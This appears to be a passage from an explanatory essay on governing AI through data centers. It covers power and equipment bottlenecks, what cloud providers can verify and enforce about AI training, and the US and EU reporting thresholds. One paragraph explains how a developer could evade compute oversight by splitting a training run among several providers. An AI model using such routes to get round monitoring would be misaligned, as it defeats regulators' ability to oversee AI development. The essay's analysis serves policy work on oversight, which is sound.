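Equipment shortages have also lasted longer than the industry expected. At the conference Pilz attended in March 2023, analysts and suppliers thought the delays were temporary. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the average wait for a large transformer in North America grew from one year before the pandemic to more than two years by 2026. Chips are also still scarce. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027.

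Developers can partly avoid relying on the grid by generating electricity on site, mostly with natural gas. xAI's Colossus used about 460 MW of gas turbines. On-site power can save a year or more, but it costs more than grid power in most markets, and turbines are now scarce too. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. The IEA calculates that a site relying on gas needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its computers and cooling require, because AI workloads fluctuate and the supply must not fail. It expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas power for data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Of the American projects it tracks by satellite, only about a fifth have started clearing land or building.

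### Cooling and local opposition

Cooling has limited growth less, because liquid cooling has spread as the experts Pilz and Heim consulted expected. A rack of ordinary servers often drew 5–10 kW, while a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 142 kW. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that such systems increasingly rely on liquid piped directly to the chips. The change has made many older buildings unsuitable for AI without extensive renovation, so AI's share of capacity has to grow mainly through new construction. This makes delays in getting power and equipment matter more.

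Pilz and Heim hardly discuss opposition from people who live near data centers. The regulatory problems they describe are mostly sustainability rules and limits on construction in places with overloaded grids, such as Dublin. The IEA now lists public acceptance among the industry's growing problems, because residents worry about electricity prices and the environment. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it is unlikely to take effect, but warn that lawsuits and local resistance can delay individual projects for years.

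They also think the high cost of delay gives governments bargaining power. A government that can speed up approval could ask developers for clean energy, investment in the grid or higher taxes in return, and many developers should be willing to pay.

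## What the report implies for governing AI through data centers

Pilz and Heim argue that governing data centers could help make the use of AI more responsible, because large models depend on these facilities, whose capacity helps outsiders estimate what each developer can do. They make this argument in six short points near the front of the report, without specifying who should regulate whom or what a rule would require. They do not propose a set of policies, and the only recommendation in their conclusion is that forecasters take the industry's bottlenecks into account.

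*Compute at Scale* refers readers to Pilz's companion piece, *An assessment of data center infrastructure's role in AI governance* (2023), for a fuller treatment. In his reading list, Heim describes the piece as an interpretation of the key findings, with some helpful models for thinking about data centers.

### Where the findings help and where they don't

The roughly 140 sites above 100 MW are hard to hide, which helps regulators. Each needs a substation, cooling equipment large enough to see from space, and often new power lines. Pilz and Heim found little evidence of concealed military capacity, though they say governments could in principle have a lot of it. The best-known government site they describe, an American campus called the Bumblehive, has a capacity of 65 MW.

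Concentrated ownership also helps, because a rule that binds a handful of cloud companies can reach many AI developers. Three companies had about two-thirds of the cloud market, and AI developers were moving towards them. Few other companies know how to run a large AI cluster, and an industry expert told Pilz that cloud companies were offering AI developers very low prices, even if that meant years without profit.

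But finding a large data center does not reveal what it is for. A 100 MW site might hold 65,000 H100s or none. Pilz and Heim warn that AI clusters are hard to tell from general-purpose ones without knowing their hardware, because both use similar buildings and comparable servers.

The owner of a data center may not know what the machines inside are computing. A colocation owner does not run its customers' machines, and a customer that is a cloud company rents its machines to others, who often don't know where the machines are. The building's owner then knows how much power the machines draw, the cloud company knows which chips they contain and who is renting them, and the developer knows what they are computing. A reporting rule aimed at "data centers" could easily fall on the building's owner, who knows the least about how the machines are used.

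### Three uses of compute in governance

Pilz and Heim were both among the 19 authors of a broader argument the following year. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, which people can copy and share. Large clusters are detectable, governments can deny people physical chips, computing power is measurable, and only a few companies can make advanced chips. Governments could use these properties in three ways:

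- **Visibility** means knowing who is developing what. Cloud providers and developers could report large training runs, and an international registry could track AI chips.
- **Allocation** means influencing which systems get built, when and by whom. Governments could direct compute to beneficial projects, spread it across more countries, or change the overall pace of AI progress.
- **Enforcement** means making developers follow the rules. Chips could have physical limits on how many of them work together, or a risky training run could require the consent of several parties.

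Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these mechanisms, if any, are desirable. They warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale and non-AI computing. Several of the enforcement ideas also require changes to the chips, which no data center operator can make alone.

### What a compute provider can see and do

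*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the companies that provide compute to AI developers. This largely solves the colocation problem, because a cloud company knows its hardware and customers even if someone else owns the building. The paper compares these companies to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and stop suspicious transactions. Compute providers would have four roles, each of which would intrude on privacy differently.

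As securers, providers protect trained models and data from theft. They control the premises, the network and the machines' basic software, so they can post guards, run firewalls, install security updates and keep customers' work separate. Heim and colleagues think these measures are enough against most opportunistic attackers if customers also protect their own systems, but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers. This role intrudes least on customers' privacy, since a provider can guard a model without knowing what it does.

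Record keeping is also easy, because providers already know each customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, as well as what hardware the customer rented and for how long. If providers kept these records, investigators could use them to trace a harmful system to its developer. But governments could misuse the records or demand too many of them. Heim and colleagues suggest giving regulators high-level usage data on request and keeping the details confidential unless a legal case requires them.

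Verification is harder, but a provider can check a customer's identity, estimate how much compute the customer used, and work out whether the machines were training a model or answering users. The provider can calculate an upper limit on compute from the bill by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the hours rented. Power draw and traffic between machines differ between training and other uses, so the provider can use them to identify the type of work.

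Researchers have trained software to recognize AI workloads this way with 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warn that real data centers are more varied than the test data and that a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider checks 200 large workloads, four of which are reportable training runs. If the software is wrong about 5% of the reportable workloads and 5% of the rest, it will probably find all four but also flag about ten others by mistake, so the provider would need to investigate further before reporting anyone.

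Checking which data a developer used, or whether it ran a safety test, currently requires access to its code and data. That would be the most serious intrusion, and Heim and colleagues reject it. They hope that "confidential computing" will eventually offer an alternative. It uses a protected area on some chips to prove a particular fact about a computation without revealing the rest, but developers had not yet fully tested it for checking AI training.

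Providers can enforce rules by suspending an account, reducing a customer's computing power, or refusing a large cluster until the customer proves that it has notified the government. Cutting off a customer is technically simple and needs no new data, but providers can't yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's work. Mistaken enforcement is also harmful, so Heim and colleagues want an appeals process.

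A developer could try to evade this oversight by splitting a training run among several providers. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the reporting threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and few companies can supply a share that large. This obstacle applies to a developer making the full tenfold jump, but one who needs only twice the threshold could use three providers.

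The scheme is weakest where the developer is its own provider. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train models in their own data centers, and such companies have little reason to report themselves. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to internal use and add whistleblower protections, licenses and direct inspections. The government has to do the supervising in these cases because the provider is not an independent check on the developer.

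### The 2023 threshold in chips and megawatts

The United States tried part of this approach. On October 30, 2023, six days before Pilz and Heim posted their report, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the rule applied to machines in a single data center, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

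Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion (9.89 × 10¹⁴) operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. With the corrected ratio of 653 chips per MW of total power, the threshold comes to:

- 10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s
- 101,000 ÷ 653 ≈ 155 MW

The order did not specify a number format. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so using that format would lower the threshold to about 51,000 chips and 77 MW. With 16-bit numbers, a typical new 20 MW site full of H100s would have had only 13% of the computing power that required reporting. The rule therefore applied only to the largest sites filled with AI chips. Colossus 2 now has nearly 15 times the threshold.

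A separate rule required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues calculate that this would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their top speed. With Nvidia's 16-bit rating, the same assumptions give a lower number:

10²⁶ ÷ (7.78 million seconds × 0.34 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 38,000 H100s

Either cluster could train a model that had to be reported, yet be too small to need reporting itself, at least on the 16-bit reading. This mattered little for American developers, who had to report the model anyway. But the order also required the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, and the order's interim definition covered only models that passed both thresholds. Under that definition, a cloud company would not have had to report a foreign customer who trained a model on 38,000 rented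 H100s for about three months.

### What became of the rules

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). That removed the basis for the reports on clusters and models.

In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The requirement originated in an order Trump issued on January 19, 2021, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) explains, and Biden's order extended it to foreign resellers and added reports on AI training. The 2021 order is not on the list of those Trump revoked in 2025, and the national emergency behind it remains in effect. The identity checks therefore still have a legal basis, but the order that called for reports on training runs has been revoked. The rule was still a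 proposal in March 2025, according to the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

The proposal was also a poor fit for AI safety because it covered all foreign customers, however little compute they used, and no American ones. Heim and colleagues wanted checks on both domestic and foreign customers, but only on the few who use enough compute to train the most advanced models.

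Since 2024, the EU has required operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computer capacity to report their energy performance, including installed power, electricity use and data traffic. Five hundred kilowatts can power only about 390 H100s, so the threshold is roughly 250 times lower than the American one was. The reports cover a site's size and efficiency, but they don't identify AI training or the customers behind it. To learn about large training runs, the EU relies on developers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required them to notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ operations.

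Most American activity concerns the local effects of data centers. The Federation of American Scientists lists transparency bills in California, Indiana, Oregon and Virginia, and warns that without a federal policy, owners may move to states with weaker rules. Minnesota has passed laws on data centers' energy and water use, according to Gizmodo. In Congress, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in early 2026, which would pause construction. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut and argues that the real challenge is democratic oversight of how AI develops. A pause on construction would also not restrict what developers train on existing clusters.

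### Few host countries, several jurisdictions

Only 32 countries host data centers suited to advanced AI development, according to an Oxford analysis cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Most of the capacity is in the United States, so other governments have little direct power over it. Any global scheme therefore depends on the United States, which has revoked its own reporting order.

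One argument for governing AI through data centers is that only a few governments have to agree. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club approach", in which the United States and its allies would sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt the oversight rules. They compare it to international standards against money laundering, which countries must meet for full access to the American banking system. A government can also claim authority over foreign data centers if the company that runs them is headquartered in its country, although this again helps the United States most.

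The club approach looks less promising than it did in 2024. It works only while the United States and its allies dominate advanced chips, and Chinese companies are now building large AI data centers with Chinese chips. The US government has also hesitated to control chip exports this broadly. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

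Companies that operate in many countries can face conflicting laws. A 2018 US law lets the government obtain data that American providers store abroad, while the EU's highest court struck down two successive agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States. Chinese companies must assist their country's intelligence services on request. Customers may reasonably fear that a foreign government will use safety checks to steal a valuable model.

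Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the customer's own government, if it is a US ally, and that government could share some of the information with Washington. They also note that European privacy law mainly protects individuals, while the customers who train the largest models are companies. This makes the conflict over personal data manageable between allies. It helps much less with conflicts over trade secrets, or with those between the United States and China, where neither government is likely to trust the other's providers.

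### Efficiency gains and smaller clusters

Better chips and algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with fewer resources, so a rule that covers only large data centers will eventually miss systems as capable as those it once covered. If better algorithms halve the compute needed each year, a model that once took a cluster of 101,000 H100s would take only about 12,600 after three years. Those chips would need 19 MW, about the size of a typical new data center in 2023.

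Pilz, Heim and Brown examined this problem in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As Heim summarizes the paper, greater efficiency lets more developers reproduce existing capabilities, but it also lets the largest investors improve their own models. Those investors may keep their lead and so discover dangerous capabilities first, and they are often in the best position to limit the harm.

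On this view, governments should keep watching the largest clusters and use the time before others catch up to prepare for the same capabilities becoming widely available. The argument does not cover specialized models that are dangerous despite needing little compute, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Regulators also cannot solve the problem just by lowering the threshold every year. By Pilz and Heim's estimates, there are three to six times as many sites above 10 MW as above 100 MW, and most of the additional sites would have nothing to do with advanced AI.
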